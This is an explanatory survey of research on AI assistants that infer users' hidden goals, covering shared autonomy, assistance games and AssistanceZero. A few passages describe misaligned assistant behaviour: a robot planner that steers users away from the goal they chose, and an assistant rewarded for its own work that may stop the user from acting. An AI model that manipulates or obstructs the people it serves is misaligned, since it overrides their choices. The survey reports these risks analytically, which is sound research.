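P(a | goal) is the probability that a user with that goal would make movement a. Suppose a user who wants a tissue would make a straight movement with probability 0.6 and a curved one with probability 0.4, while for a user who wants a nearby cup the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. The straight movement scores 0.18 and the curved one 1.39. The robot adds this score, with a weight, to a measure of progress toward the goal. In studies with 20 people in simulation and 15 using a real robot arm, users understood the robot's beliefs better and put less effort into steering than with standard shared autonomy.

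Goal averaging tends to produce the opposite kind of movement. A movement that helps with both the tissue and the cup gives the user little evidence about which one the robot predicts they want.

### Scoring help across sampled goals

With three objects on a table, a program can calculate a value for every goal. Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *NOPA*, built a helper for simulated apartments, where someone might be setting a table, filling the dishwasher or stocking the fridge. Different numbers of objects and different places to put them give 661 possible goals. NOPA considers only 20 goals at a time:

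1. A neural network compares the apartment with how it looked at the start and proposes 20 goals.
2. For each one, a planner predicts what the person will do over the next 15 steps.
3. If the person does something that is not in the predicted plan, the helper drops that proposal. It draws 20 new ones when none are left or after 15 steps.
4. The helper scores possible subgoals, such as a plate on the kitchen table, and takes the first step toward the best one.

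Dropping a goal after one unexpected action is harsher than Bayes' rule, but a wrongly dropped goal can return in the next draw.

The score of a subgoal e is:

V(e) = w₁ · p(e) · max(L_person − L_helper, 0) − w₂ · L_helper − w₃ · D

p(e) is the share of the proposals in which the subgoal e is part of the final goal or the predicted plan. L_person and L_helper are the numbers of steps the person and the helper would need to achieve e. D measures how much further e would move the apartment from its original state, so the helper has a reason to put back things that nobody needs.

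Suppose half the proposals put the plates on the kitchen table and half put them on the coffee table. Putting a plate on the kitchen table would take the person 40 steps and the helper 12. With w₁ and w₂ both set to 1, as in the experiments, and leaving out D, the score is 0.5 × 28 − 12 = 2. All 20 predicted plans include the person holding a plate, which would take the person 30 steps and the helper 10. Handing over a plate scores 1 × 20 − 10 = 10, so the helper does that instead of guessing which table is right.

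Early in the task, perhaps only 4 of the 20 proposals involve plates. Handing one over then scores 0.2 × 20 − 10 = −6. Anything already in place scores zero, so the helper stands still and watches. It waits because helping would probably waste effort. The score gives no value to what the helper might learn.

Puig and colleagues measured the speedup, which is the number of steps the person needs alone divided by the number they need with help, minus 1. A helper that knew the goal achieved a speedup of 1.29, cutting the number of steps by about 56%. NOPA did better than all the other helpers that had to infer the goal, including one that planned for the single most probable goal. Its advantage over that helper was greater when the neural network had trained on 300 example tasks instead of 6,000, so considering many goals helped more when the predictions were worse.

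Another method used NOPA's goal inference but planned separately for each proposed goal and took the most common first action. NOPA outperformed this method too, which suggests that both its goal inference and its way of scoring subgoals mattered.

One of the weaker helpers that Puig and colleagues tested picked the subgoal most common across randomly chosen goals, without inferring the person's own goal. It used an idea from *AvE* (2020), which measures how much a person can affect their surroundings by the logarithm of the number of distinguishable future states they can reach. The helper in *AvE* tries to increase this number so that the person can more easily do whatever they want. In a home with hundreds of possible tasks, help that suits the average task is often useless for the one the person is doing.

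In those comparisons, a program played the part of the person. Puig and colleagues also asked 10 people to control the character in 40 trials, some alone and some with one of three helpers. The ranking of the helpers stayed the same, and NOPA's speedup with people did not differ significantly from its speedup with the program. But 10 tasks are too few to reliably detect a moderate difference.

NOPA's list of goals comes from five kinds of task that the researchers defined. *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) deals with robot arms in less predictable settings, and treats choosing the likely goals as a separate problem that the robot must solve before it can infer which one the user has in mind.

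### Averaging the values or sampling a goal

A program that is unsure of the user's goal could also pick one goal at random, weighted by probability, and follow the best plan for it. This method is easy to confuse with goal averaging. For example, *Skill-informed Data-driven Haptic Nudges for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (2026) uses the name QMDP for a method that samples one possible state and takes the best action for it.

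*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) compared the two. Its assistant, CLIPS, infers a person's goal from both their actions and their spoken instructions. It assumes the person has a plan for both themselves and the assistant and mentions part of it, and it uses a language model to estimate how likely someone with each possible plan would be to say those words. If the person asks for "the red key" when there are three red keys, CLIPS can work out which one they mean from where they are going.

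The experiments used 30 problems in a grid world where the person wants one of four gems, often behind locked doors, and 25 household problems. The person was simulated, and the assistant did not update its belief after the instruction. In the table, plan length and the person's cost are relative to averaging, and precision is the share of the assistant's chosen forms of help that were right.

| Problems and method | Plan length | Person's cost | Precision |
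|---|---|---|---|
| Gems, averaging values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Gems, sampling a goal | 1.09 | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Household, averaging values | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Household, sampling a goal | 1.22 | 1.33 | 0.59 |

One of the gem problems shows why averaging did better. The person asks the assistant to unlock a red door, but there are two. CLIPS estimates that the person probably wants the blue gem but might want the green one. Door 2 is on the fastest route to the blue gem, but using the key there puts the green gem out of reach. Door 3 leads to both. The averaging assistant unlocked Door 3, while the sampling one unlocked Door 2 in 66% of runs.

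As a made-up example, suppose the blue gem is the goal with probability 0.66 and is 10 steps away through Door 2 or 12 through Door 3. The green gem is the goal with probability 0.34 and is 10 steps away through Door 3. It can't be reached through Door 2, and that failure counts as 100 steps. Door 2 then averages 0.66 × 10 + 0.34 × 100 = 40.6 steps, and Door 3 averages 0.66 × 12 + 0.34 × 10 = 11.3. An assistant that samples a single goal doesn't compare these averages. Whenever it draws the blue gem, it compares only 10 steps with 12 and prefers Door 2. An assistant that always planned for the most likely goal would unlock Door 2 every time.

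Averaging keeps several goals reachable because it includes each action's cost under every goal, but this protection depends on the goals' probabilities. If the green gem had a probability of only 0.01, the average cost would be 10.9 for Door 2 and about 12 for Door 3, so the assistant would choose Door 2, giving up the green gem to save the person two steps.

CLIPS inferred the wrong goal in only one gem problem, where the person had acted inefficiently. Sampling did better there because it sometimes drew the right goal by chance, while the averaging assistant confidently did the wrong thing. Choosing a goal at random gives some protection against a wrong belief, but in the other problems it made the assistant less helpful.

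Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also had 100 people each judge what the assistant should do in 15 of the gem problems. The choices made by averaging correlated at 0.96 with people's average judgments. So people agreed with the assistant's choices, but none of them received its help. The assistant couldn't ask what someone meant, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues said that choosing when to ask would require planning over future beliefs.

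When the assistant had only the person's actions to go on, letting it keep updating its belief shortened plans in the gem problems from 68% longer than those of the full CLIPS system to 15% longer. For the full system, updating made plans 1% shorter in the gem problems but 12% longer in the household ones, with a wide margin of error. The increase came from one household problem, where the assistant and the simulated person kept reacting to each other without making progress. The simulated person was programmed to stop relying on the assistant if its behavior seemed unhelpful.

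## Users who respond to the assistant's plan, from 2016

A fixed user policy assigns the same probabilities to the user's actions in a given situation, whatever the assistant plans to do next. It therefore can't represent people who come to rely on the assistant's help or push against it, as some did in the grasping study. It also can't represent users who choose actions to teach the assistant. For example, a cook who knows a helper is watching may start with the ingredient that reveals the recipe, even if a different order would be easier.

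*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the user a second decision-maker. In its model, called CIRL but now better known as the assistance game, the user and the assistant share a reward that only the user knows at first. The name CIRL comes from inverse reinforcement learning, an older method that infers what someone wants by watching them and assuming that they act well on their own behalf. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that Fern and colleagues had treated the user as part of the environment, which leaves the user no incentive to teach the assistant.

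### A best response and a best pair

One example shows how a user can benefit from teaching a robot. The two make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the user and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The user makes two items while the robot watches. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

A user who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item is worth more. If θ is 0.49, a staple is worth 0.51, so the user makes two staples. The robot's best response is to make 90 more, and the 92 staples are worth 92 × 0.51 = 46.9. But if the user makes one of each item, the robot concludes that they value both equally and makes 50 more of each. The resulting 51 of each are worth 51 in total. The user loses 0.02 in value on the items they make themselves but gains about 4 overall.

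Making one of each is better for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (about 0.45 to 0.55). The robot's replies are still the best ones when users do this, so neither side can gain by changing its policy alone. The robot's policy was already a best response to users who ignored it, but the two policies together did better once users took the robot into account.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated users who demonstrated a route across a grid to a robot that then had to collect rewards by itself. An ordinary expert went straight to the best spot and stayed there, while a teaching user also visited other rewarding areas. Over 500 random reward functions, the robot did significantly better after the teaching user's demonstrations. It learned most when it assumed that users were moderately rational. A robot that assumes random behavior learns nothing from a route, and one that assumes perfect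 behavior can't distinguish between the many rewards that predict the same route.

### The generalized Bellman update

Finding the best pair of policies can be reduced to a POMDP for an imaginary coordinator who doesn't know the goal. On each turn, the coordinator chooses an action for the assistant and a rule that tells the user what to do under each possible goal. The number of choices is:

(user actions)^(number of goals) × (assistant actions)

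With four actions each and six goals, this comes to 4^6 × 4 = 16,384 choices per turn. The reduction also assumes that the user always picks the best action.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed both problems. A Bellman update calculates the value of acting now from the values of what can follow, so the planner works backwards from the end of the task. When it evaluates a plan, it therefore already has the assistant's later reply to every possible user action. The user knows the goal, so the planner can calculate what each action is worth to them instead of trying every rule:

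Q(s, u, σ) = Σ T(s′ | s, u, a) · V(s′, σ_u)

V(s, σ) = R(s) + γ · Σ P(u | Q) · Q(s, u, σ)

The state s includes the user's goal. The plan σ consists of the assistant's action a now and a follow-up plan σ_u for each user action u. T gives the probability of each next state s′, R is the immediate reward, and γ discounts later rewards. The first sum runs over next states and the second over user actions. The assistant averages V over its belief about the user's goal and chooses the plan with the highest average.

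P(u | Q) is the probability that the user takes action u given the values of all their actions. The user can be perfectly rational, follow the Boltzmann formula, or follow any other rule that depends only on these values. In earlier sections, the Boltzmann user's Q was the value of working alone, but here it accounts for the assistant's replies. In the example with six goals, the planner now has 4 choices per turn instead of 16,384.

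Two recipes from the paper show how the update works. A sandwich needs one meat and two bread, and soup needs one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. In each of two rounds, the user and the assistant can each prepare one ingredient or do nothing. They earn 1 if the finished dish is exactly right. Consider the plan in which the assistant prepares meat first and bread second, whatever the user does. If the user makes no mistakes in the second round, their first action has these values:

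| User's first action | Value if they want soup | Value if they want a sandwich |
|---|---|---|
| Tomatoes | 1 | 0 |
| Bread | 0 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| Meat | 0 | 0 |

A rational user can complete either dish, so the plan is worth 1 without discounting. A Boltzmann user with β = 2 makes a successful first move with probability 0.71 for soup and 0.88 for a sandwich. If the assistant considers both dishes equally likely, the plan is worth about 0.80 with this user.

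The calculation assumes that the user knows the assistant's plan. Malik and colleagues compared this user with one who ignores the assistant and picks at random among the ingredients their recipe needs. If the second user starts with bread, the probability that they want a sandwich rises only from 0.5 to 0.6. In the jointly optimal solution, the user starts with tomatoes if they want soup and does nothing if they want a sandwich. Doing nothing would waste a turn for someone cooking alone, but here the assistant can infer from it that the user doesn't want soup. The jointly optimal pair always made the right dish, while the pair with a user who ignored the assistant failed up to half the time.

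The update made exact planning much faster in cooking problems with two ingredients:

| Number of recipes | Standard update | Generalized update |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 394.5 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

With three ingredients, the standard method had not finished after two hours, while the new one took five seconds. Malik and colleagues also built the update into POMCP, the tree search described earlier. For each goal, their version keeps a running estimate of each user action's value and uses it to choose the simulated user's actions. With four ingredients, four recipes and 30,000 simulations, it achieved an average value of 0.63, compared with 0.43 for ordinary POMCP. They solved one problem with about 10^10 states. But plans still branch on every user action, so long tasks remain hard.

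### Agreeing on what an action means

A teaching user's best action depends on how the assistant will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on how the user chooses actions. In *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017) looked for user and assistant policies that are consistent with each other. In their cooking game with four recipes and a simulated Boltzmann user with β = 5, the user and assistant made the right dish 97% of the time when they followed such policies, compared with 46% when the user ignored the assistant's beliefs and the assistant expected this.

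There may be several consistent pairs. Fisac and colleagues give the example of a user with a red and a blue button and a robot that can fetch a red or a blue object. Pressing blue for the blue object works, but so does pressing blue for the red one if both sides expect it. In the recipe example, bread would signal a sandwich just as well as doing nothing would. People often settle on the most obvious convention, but a planner that computes a solution by itself may choose a different one.

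### A method that needs one round

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, use someone working alone as the starting point for a shared code. Their method, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response (PPBR), reasons through four models in turn:

1. A user working alone chooses by the Boltzmann formula.
2. A literal assistant interprets each action as coming from that user. It usually gives the best reply but sometimes makes a mistake.
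3. A teaching user chooses actions by anticipating the literal assistant's replies.
4. The real assistant interprets each action as coming from the teaching user, and gives the best reply.

The method extends goal averaging to two players by scoring each pair of actions as if both will know the goal from the next round on.

In the paper's example, a tower of two blocks needs two more. The goal is either "wide", with both new blocks at the side, or "tall", with one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1. The user places the first block and the assistant places the second. Suppose the assistant initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to wide and 0.8 to tall.

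Someone building a wide structure alone must place a block at the side. Someone building a tall one can start in either place, so they choose the side half the time. After seeing a block at the side, the literal assistant raises its probability of wide from 0.2 to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 1/3. It still assigns tall a higher probability, so it puts its block on top. A user who wants the wide structure cannot get it. This happens whenever the initial probability of wide is below one third, even if the assistant assumes a perfectly rational user.

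The teaching user knows that the literal assistant sometimes makes mistakes. If the user wants the tall structure, starting on top makes the assistant certain of that, while starting at the side makes a mistake more likely. With β = 1 for the literal assistant, the expected rewards are 1.76 for starting on top and 1.32 for starting at the side. The teaching user therefore starts on top to get the tall structure and at the side to get the wide one. If the real assistant expects this user to be perfectly rational, it takes a block at the side as proof that the user wants the wide structure and places its own block there too.

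Lazarski and Fernández Fisac proved that the method gives an optimal pair of policies for the whole task under two conditions:

- For every goal, the teaching user's best actions are different from their best actions for any other goal.
- Signaling has no cost. Each of those actions, followed by the best reply, earns as much as the pair could if the assistant had known the goal from the start.

The proof also takes the limit in which both sides are perfectly rational. The method checks the two conditions itself. Once the known-goal values are available, its running time is proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions on each side.

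The first condition requires at least as many user actions as goals. Someone with 226 possible folders and only a few links to click can't indicate which folder they want with one click. The office-supplies example fails the second condition because the user with θ = 0.49 gave up 0.02 to send the signal.

The experiments are calculations for the block-building problem, without human participants. As the user became more rational, the literal assistant's belief leveled off, while the PPBR assistant's belief in the right goal approached 1. But when the initial belief in wide is below one third and the literal assistant rarely makes mistakes, a user who wants the tall structure has almost no reason to prefer starting on top. The user must then be very rational to give a clear signal, and the rationality required grows exponentially with the literal assistant's own β.

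### Learning a code over many rounds

The user and the assistant could instead learn a code through practice. In the repeated games that Ananthakrishnan and colleagues studied, the assistant never sees the user's preference, but both players see the reward after each round.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient algorithms that reach the limit mentioned earlier, 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best pair's reward. Over T rounds, the total shortfall from this target grows roughly as T^(3/4), or as T^(1/2) if the user and assistant agree beforehand on how a sequence of user actions encodes a new assistant policy. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds is a tenth without this agreement and a hundredth with it.

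The constant comes from the problem of choosing how the assistant should respond to each user action. These responses form a menu, from which the user picks whichever suits their current preference. If the user has k actions that only serve as signals, the best menu contains the k responses that together satisfy the most preferences. Computer scientists call the problem of finding these responses the maximum coverage problem.

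A simple method is to keep adding the response that satisfies the most preferences not yet covered. With k signals, each addition closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best menu, so after k additions the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)^k of the best menu's value. This limit is 25% for two signals and 35% for ten, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as k grows, so the method guarantees about 63% of the best value. Guaranteeing a better fraction for every k is NP-hard. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues use a more elaborate method because the user's actions in their games can also affect the reward directly. The 63% guarantee is for the worst case, and easier games could allow much better results.

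The guarantees require the user, like the assistant, to follow a prescribed algorithm. The user must repeatedly calculate a good pair of policies from past preferences, follow their own half, and change policy rarely enough for the assistant to adapt, which few people would do. The assistant must also see the reward after every round, which a user might not report. Preferences can change between rounds, but not in reaction to earlier play. If they could, then in some games with two user actions, any pair of learning algorithms would earn at least a sixth of a point less per round than the best fixed pair of policies, out of a maximum of one point.

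### When the user is not teaching

An assistant that expects to be taught may read too much into the actions of someone who is only doing the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, compared literal users, who pursue the goal directly, with teaching users, who choose actions that inform a literal assistant. They proved this ranking of the expected results:

teaching user, assistant that expects teaching ≥ teaching user, literal assistant ≥ literal user, literal assistant ≥ literal user, assistant that expects teaching

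The first and last inequalities hold because each assistant is the best response to the user it expects. The middle one holds because a user who teaches does, by definition, at least as well with a literal assistant as a user who acts literally. Milli and Dragan concluded that the literal assistant is more robust, because mistaking a teaching user for a literal one never gives a worse result than the opposite mistake.

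But the designer chooses the assistant, not the user, so they need to compare the two assistants with the same user. Malik and colleagues made this comparison in a cooking game with four recipes. The table shows how often the pair made the right dish when the user was noisy and each assistant expected noise:

| Simulated user | Assistant that expects teaching | Literal assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 96.9% | 75.2% |
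| Literal | 40.9% | 48.4% |

These results follow the ranking, but they don't favor the literal assistant overall. The assistant that expects teaching does 21.7 percentage points better than the literal assistant when the user teaches, and 7.5 points worse when the user is literal. It would therefore be the better choice if more than about a quarter of users taught. However, each simulated user matched one of the two models exactly, and real people may not.

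Milli and Dragan tested the models on routes that Ho and colleagues had collected in 2016 from 60 people. The participants crossed grids with tiles in three colors, and each color could be safe or subtract points. Some knew that another person would learn from their route and that they would earn a bonus for that person's score. Each model had to infer from the routes which colors were safe. The model that assumed people were teaching did worse than the literal one, even on routes from people who were trying to teach, although the difference in that group was not statistically significant.

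One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The teaching model was the better fit for only 70% of people in the teaching group. In simulations where 30% of the supposed teachers acted literally, the accuracy of the program that used the teaching model fell to 90%, while the program that used the literal model was hardly affected. But this drop was too small to explain the results with real people, so real people must also have differed from the model in other ways. A mixture of the two models predicted people's moves much better, but using it didn't improve the program's inferences.

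Milli and Dragan showed with a small example that better predictions can make inferences worse. To adapt their example to folders, suppose we have nine recorded clicks, three from users who want folder A and six from users who want B. One of the A clicks and two of the B clicks are on a shared link, and the rest are on links that only one group uses. An accurate model gives the shared link probability 1/3 under both goals, so with equal starting probabilities, a click on it leaves the belief at 0.5 for each. A second model wrongly gives the shared link probability 2/3 under B. It predicts the clicks less well, but after a click on the shared link it gives B a probability of 2/3, which matches the records. Its error compensates for the mistaken assumption that A and B are equally common. If the starting probability of B were 2/3, the accurate model would make the better inferences.

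Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that an assistant that expects teaching responds more to what the user does, and so gives them more control even when its model is wrong. In the block example, if 20% of users want the wide structure, the literal assistant always builds the tall one and is right 80% of the time. The PPBR assistant succeeds with everyone who wants the wide structure. But if all users act literally, half of those who want the tall one start at the side and get the wrong structure, so the PPBR assistant is right only 60% of the time. It reaches 80% if half the users who want the tall structure have learned to start on top, and 100% if they all have.

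People may teach more readily when they know it will help. In a pilot study by Malik and colleagues, 12 people cooked with two virtual robots and were told which one expected to be taught. With two to four recipes, the robots did about equally well. With five, the robot that expected teaching was significantly more successful. Ten participants preferred that robot. Many said they behaved similarly with both, and one described choosing ingredients to rule out the wrong recipes as quickly as possible.

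### Users who adapt, and assistants that steer them

A user may also need to learn what the assistant can do. Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a robot that clears bottles from a table while a person puts cups in a bin. The robot can't lift the farther bottle unless the person empties it first, and it may knock the bin off the table unless the person moves it. People don't know this at first, so they only clear the cups. The reward is the number of objects in the bins at the end of a round:

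| Robot's action | Person only clears cups | Person also moves the bin | Person also moves the bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Pick up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pick up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The model assumes that after seeing an action fail, the person learns the right response to that action with probability 0.9. If the robot tries to pick up both bottles in all three rounds, the expected rewards are 0, 3.6 and 3.96, for a total of 7.56, compared with 6 for doing nothing. The robot therefore fails on purpose in the first round so that the person can learn how to respond.

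Nikolaidis and colleagues compared this robot with one that assumed people would learn everything from any failure. The second robot tried the nearer bottle first and then both, but the first failure had taught people nothing about the heavy bottle. In a study with 60 participants, the robot that modeled partial learning earned 42% more when it had to infer what people had learned, and 52% more when the experimenter asked them and told the robot.

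In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017), Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues modeled a user whose goal can change. The user steers a robot arm toward the left bottle with a joystick, but the robot's program rates the right one higher, perhaps because the left one is too heavy. If the user sees the robot heading for the right bottle, they switch to that goal with probability α, their adaptability. The robot has to infer both α and the user's current goal from the joystick input.

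The planner receives a reward for reaching a bottle, whichever one the user wanted, and a penalty for each step on which the robot seems to pursue a different goal from the user's. Nikolaidis and colleagues point out that without the penalty, the robot would ignore the user and always go to the bottle it considers better.

Suppose the right-hand bottle is worth 20, the left-hand one is worth 10, each is six steps away, and there is a penalty of 2 for each step on which the robot and user disagree. If the user wants the left-hand bottle and never switches, insisting on the right-hand one earns 20 − 12 = 8, so the robot follows the user and earns 10. If the user switches with probability 0.5 after each step, they disagree for about two steps on average. Insisting then earns about 16, so the robot steers the user to the right-hand bottle. In an experiment with 51 people, a robot that planned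 this way led to significantly better team performance than one that followed the participants' preferences, and people still trusted it.

If the left bottle is too heavy, the user will probably be glad that the robot steered them away from it. But the score would still be 16 if they wanted the left bottle because it held their drink. The planner counts their change of goal as a gain because it ends the penalty and makes the larger reward easier to collect. A more adaptable user is therefore easier to steer, even when the planner is wrong about which bottle is better.

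Basing the reward on whatever the user wants at the end would create a similar incentive. Suppose the user wants a folder 8 clicks away, and the assistant can persuade them to settle for one that is 2 clicks away. The planner would count this as saving 6 clicks. If the planner scored the result by the user's original goal, it would gain nothing from persuading them. But then a user giving up on the left bottle after learning that the robot can't lift it would also count as a failure.

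## Search guided by neural networks in a Minecraft building task, 2025

AssistanceZero, which Laidlaw and colleagues presented in 2025, plans against a fixed user model, as the earlier tree searches did, but uses a neural network to make predictions about the goal and the user. Most of the planners described so far need a list of the user's possible goals or a way to sample a manageable number of them. AssistanceZero needs neither, which allowed it to help in a building task with about 10^400 possible goals.

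### A house that only the user can see

The task is a simplified version of Minecraft in which a user and an assistant build a house together. The building space has 11 × 10 × 10 = 1,100 locations, and each holds one of ten types of block, including air. The user sees a transparent blueprint of the finished house. The assistant sees only the blocks already in place and the user's actions. On each turn, each player can move one step, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Since placing a block means choosing a location and a type, the game has over 20,000 possible actions, though most are invalid at any moment.

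The houses come from CraftAssist, an earlier project in which people built whatever house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues scaled some down to fit and kept others out of training for use in tests. The assistant can do some tasks while knowing little about the house the user wants. For example, once the user has outlined the foundation, it can dig out the inside. Adding decorations requires much more specific information.

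The players share a score, which rises by 1 point for each correct placement or removal and falls by 1 for each wrong one. A finished house yields the same total whoever builds it, because removing a wrong block earns back the point lost by placing it. The assistant's help is valuable because it speeds up the work, and the planner discounts later points. It multiplies each point by 0.95 for every turn before it arrives, so a point 20 turns away counts for only 0.36.

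Ten types of block in just 400 locations allow 10^400 combinations. Goal averaging would need a known-goal value for each one, and Bayes' rule would need a probability for each. Sampling doesn't solve the problem, because even a thousand random houses would almost certainly not include the right one. Twenty proposals at a time were enough for NOPA, the apartment helper, because it had only 661 goals. Listing the training houses would also fail, because the list would not include the test houses.

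AssistanceZero instead predicts the type of block at each location separately, which takes 11,000 probabilities. These predictions leave out how the blocks at different locations are related. If the walls are equally likely to be all stone or all wood, every wall location gets 0.5 for each, just as it would if stone and wood were mixed at random. But the points for placing a block depend only on its location, so the separate probabilities are enough to calculate an action's expected points. Once the user places a stone block in the walls, the network can raise the probability of stone for the rest of them.

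*MindZero* (2026) describes another way to do without a list of possible goals. In a simpler construction task, where a person wants to put together two blocks of particular colors, a model generates plausible goals from scratch at every step. This keeps each goal whole, but the helper can still do harm if it commits to a wrong one too early.

### Four predictions in one search

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining tree search with a neural network. AlphaZero can calculate the result of any move from the rules of the game. An assistant can't do this, because the next state depends on the user's action and the points depend on the hidden house. AssistanceZero's network therefore makes two extra predictions. Its input is the history of the game so far, and it has four outputs:

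| Output | What it predicts | How the search uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | How often the search would choose each assistant action | To decide which actions to try |
| Value | The discounted points still to come | To score the end of a simulation |
| Goal | The type of block at each location | To estimate the points from each action |
| User action | The probability of each user action | To simulate the user |

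Each simulation follows these steps:

1. Choose an assistant action by the formula below.
2. Draw the user's action from the user-action output.
3. Work out the new state, and estimate the points from the goal output.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the history is new. Add it to the tree and run the network on it.
5. Add the network's value estimate to the points along the path, with discounting, and update the average for each action taken.

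The formula in step 1 picks the action with the highest value of:

V(h, a) + c · P(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

V(h, a) is the average result of taking action a after history h, P(a | h) is the policy output, and N counts simulations as before. POMCP tries every untried action first, which would use up a small number of simulations when there are thousands of actions, so here the bonus depends on the policy output. After 25 simulations, an untried action with a policy probability of 0.2 has a bonus of 1.0c, while one with a probability of 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.0005c and will probably never be tried. To narrow the choice further, the search first picks a kind of action, such as placing a block, and then picks the location and type.

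AssistanceZero predicts the user's next action from the history alone and predicts the house again after each simulated action, instead of drawing a complete goal for each simulation as POMCP does. The search can therefore account for what the assistant might learn from the user, at least over the few turns it looks ahead.

AssistanceZero scores the user's action with the goal prediction made after that action, because the action is evidence about the house. Suppose the network gives a location a 0.3 probability of being stone, and the simulated user then places stone there, which raises the probability to 0.95. The user's action is worth an expected 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 points under the new prediction, but would be worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 under the old one, as if the user had placed the block without knowing the goal. The assistant's own action reveals nothing about the house, so AssistanceZero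 scores it with the prediction from before the user's action.

### Training the network

The assistant practices with a user model in a simulator that runs about 100 times as fast as Minecraft. In each round of training, 256 copies of the game run for 64 turns each, and the assistant runs 100 simulations before every action. The program then adjusts the network to fit the results better and uses it in the next round. The 500 rounds total about 8.2 million turns and over 800 million simulations.

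The adjustments reduce a loss with five parts:

loss = w₁ · KL(search ‖ policy) + w₂ · (value − return)² − w₃ · log P(house) + w₄ · KL(new goal prediction ‖ old goal prediction) − w₅ · log P(user's action)

The weights w₁ to w₅ set the importance of each part, and the program averages the loss over all the turns in a stretch of play.

- The policy part moves the policy output toward the choices that the search made.
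- The value part is the squared difference between the predicted points and the discounted points that actually followed.
- The house part penalizes the network for giving the true house a low probability. The assistant can't see the house while it builds, but the training program can use it afterwards to grade the prediction.
- The part that compares two goal predictions keeps the new one close to the one the network made during play. Laidlaw and colleagues added it because the network tended to fit the most recent houses too closely.
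- The user-action part penalizes the network for giving a low probability to what the user did.

In a smaller test, removing the comparison between goal predictions reduced the assistant's share of the house from 25.2% to 18.1%, though both figures have margins of error of about five points. Removing the network's memory of earlier turns made the assistant useless, even though the assistant could still see which player had last changed each location.

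With real users, the design of the finished house would be available for training only after they had built it. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* describes a public demonstration that worked this way, following the AssistanceZero setup but retraining its assistant on a recording after each player completed an episode. Gensyn has since stopped maintaining the demonstration, according to its *BlockAssist (Paused)*.

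### Learning without planning

An assistant can also learn which actions work without predicting their consequences, an approach called model-free learning. One popular method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced as a simple and general way to train a policy. PPO lets the current policy act for a while and records the rewards. It then makes an action more likely if the results that followed were better than expected, and less likely if they were worse. It repeats this many times, and the finished policy acts without any search.

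PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the blueprint. When the house was hidden, it barely helped. Laidlaw and colleagues tested it on 1,000 unfamiliar houses with a user model that imitated recorded players, and compared it with AssistanceZero, which had trained with the same user model:

| Assistant | House completed | User's placements and removals | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
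| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| PPO without memory, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| AssistanceZero without search in the test | 80.2% | 158 | 27.3% |

AssistanceZero reduced the user's actions by 21%, and the pair completed more of the house. For each percentage point of the house completed, the user needed about 30% fewer actions than when building alone.

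Laidlaw and colleagues believe that PPO failed because its rewards were too noisy. The assistant and the user share a score, so the assistant's reward includes points from the user's actions, which it controls only indirectly. Even a sensible action sometimes loses a point because the assistant doesn't know what the house should look like. PPO had to learn both to predict the house and to act on that prediction from this reward alone. Early in training, the clearest pattern was that placing and breaking blocks usually lost points, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing.

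The user's points can greatly increase the number of examples PPO needs. Suppose a block has a 0.7 chance of being right, and placing it earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, for an average of 0.4 points. A search with an accurate goal prediction can calculate this average before the assistant acts. PPO has to estimate it from rewards that are mixed with whatever the user earns over the following turns. If the user's points vary with a standard deviation of 3, PPO needs about 250 examples of the situation before the average is two standard errors above zero. Without the user's points, it would need about 21.

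One experiment suggests that poor prediction was not PPO's only problem. Laidlaw and colleagues trained PPO's network to predict the house directly, with the same loss as AssistanceZero. Adding this training to the best of their 21 PPO variants reduced the assistant's share of the house from 7.2% to 2.8%. PPO still had to learn from the noisy rewards how to use the prediction, whereas AssistanceZero used its own prediction to calculate the expected points from each action.

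### Rewarding the assistant for its own work

Two of the PPO assistants in the table did better partly because they received points only for their own placements and removals. This removed the noise from the user's points, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous, because the assistant may have an incentive to stop the user from acting so that it can take those actions itself.

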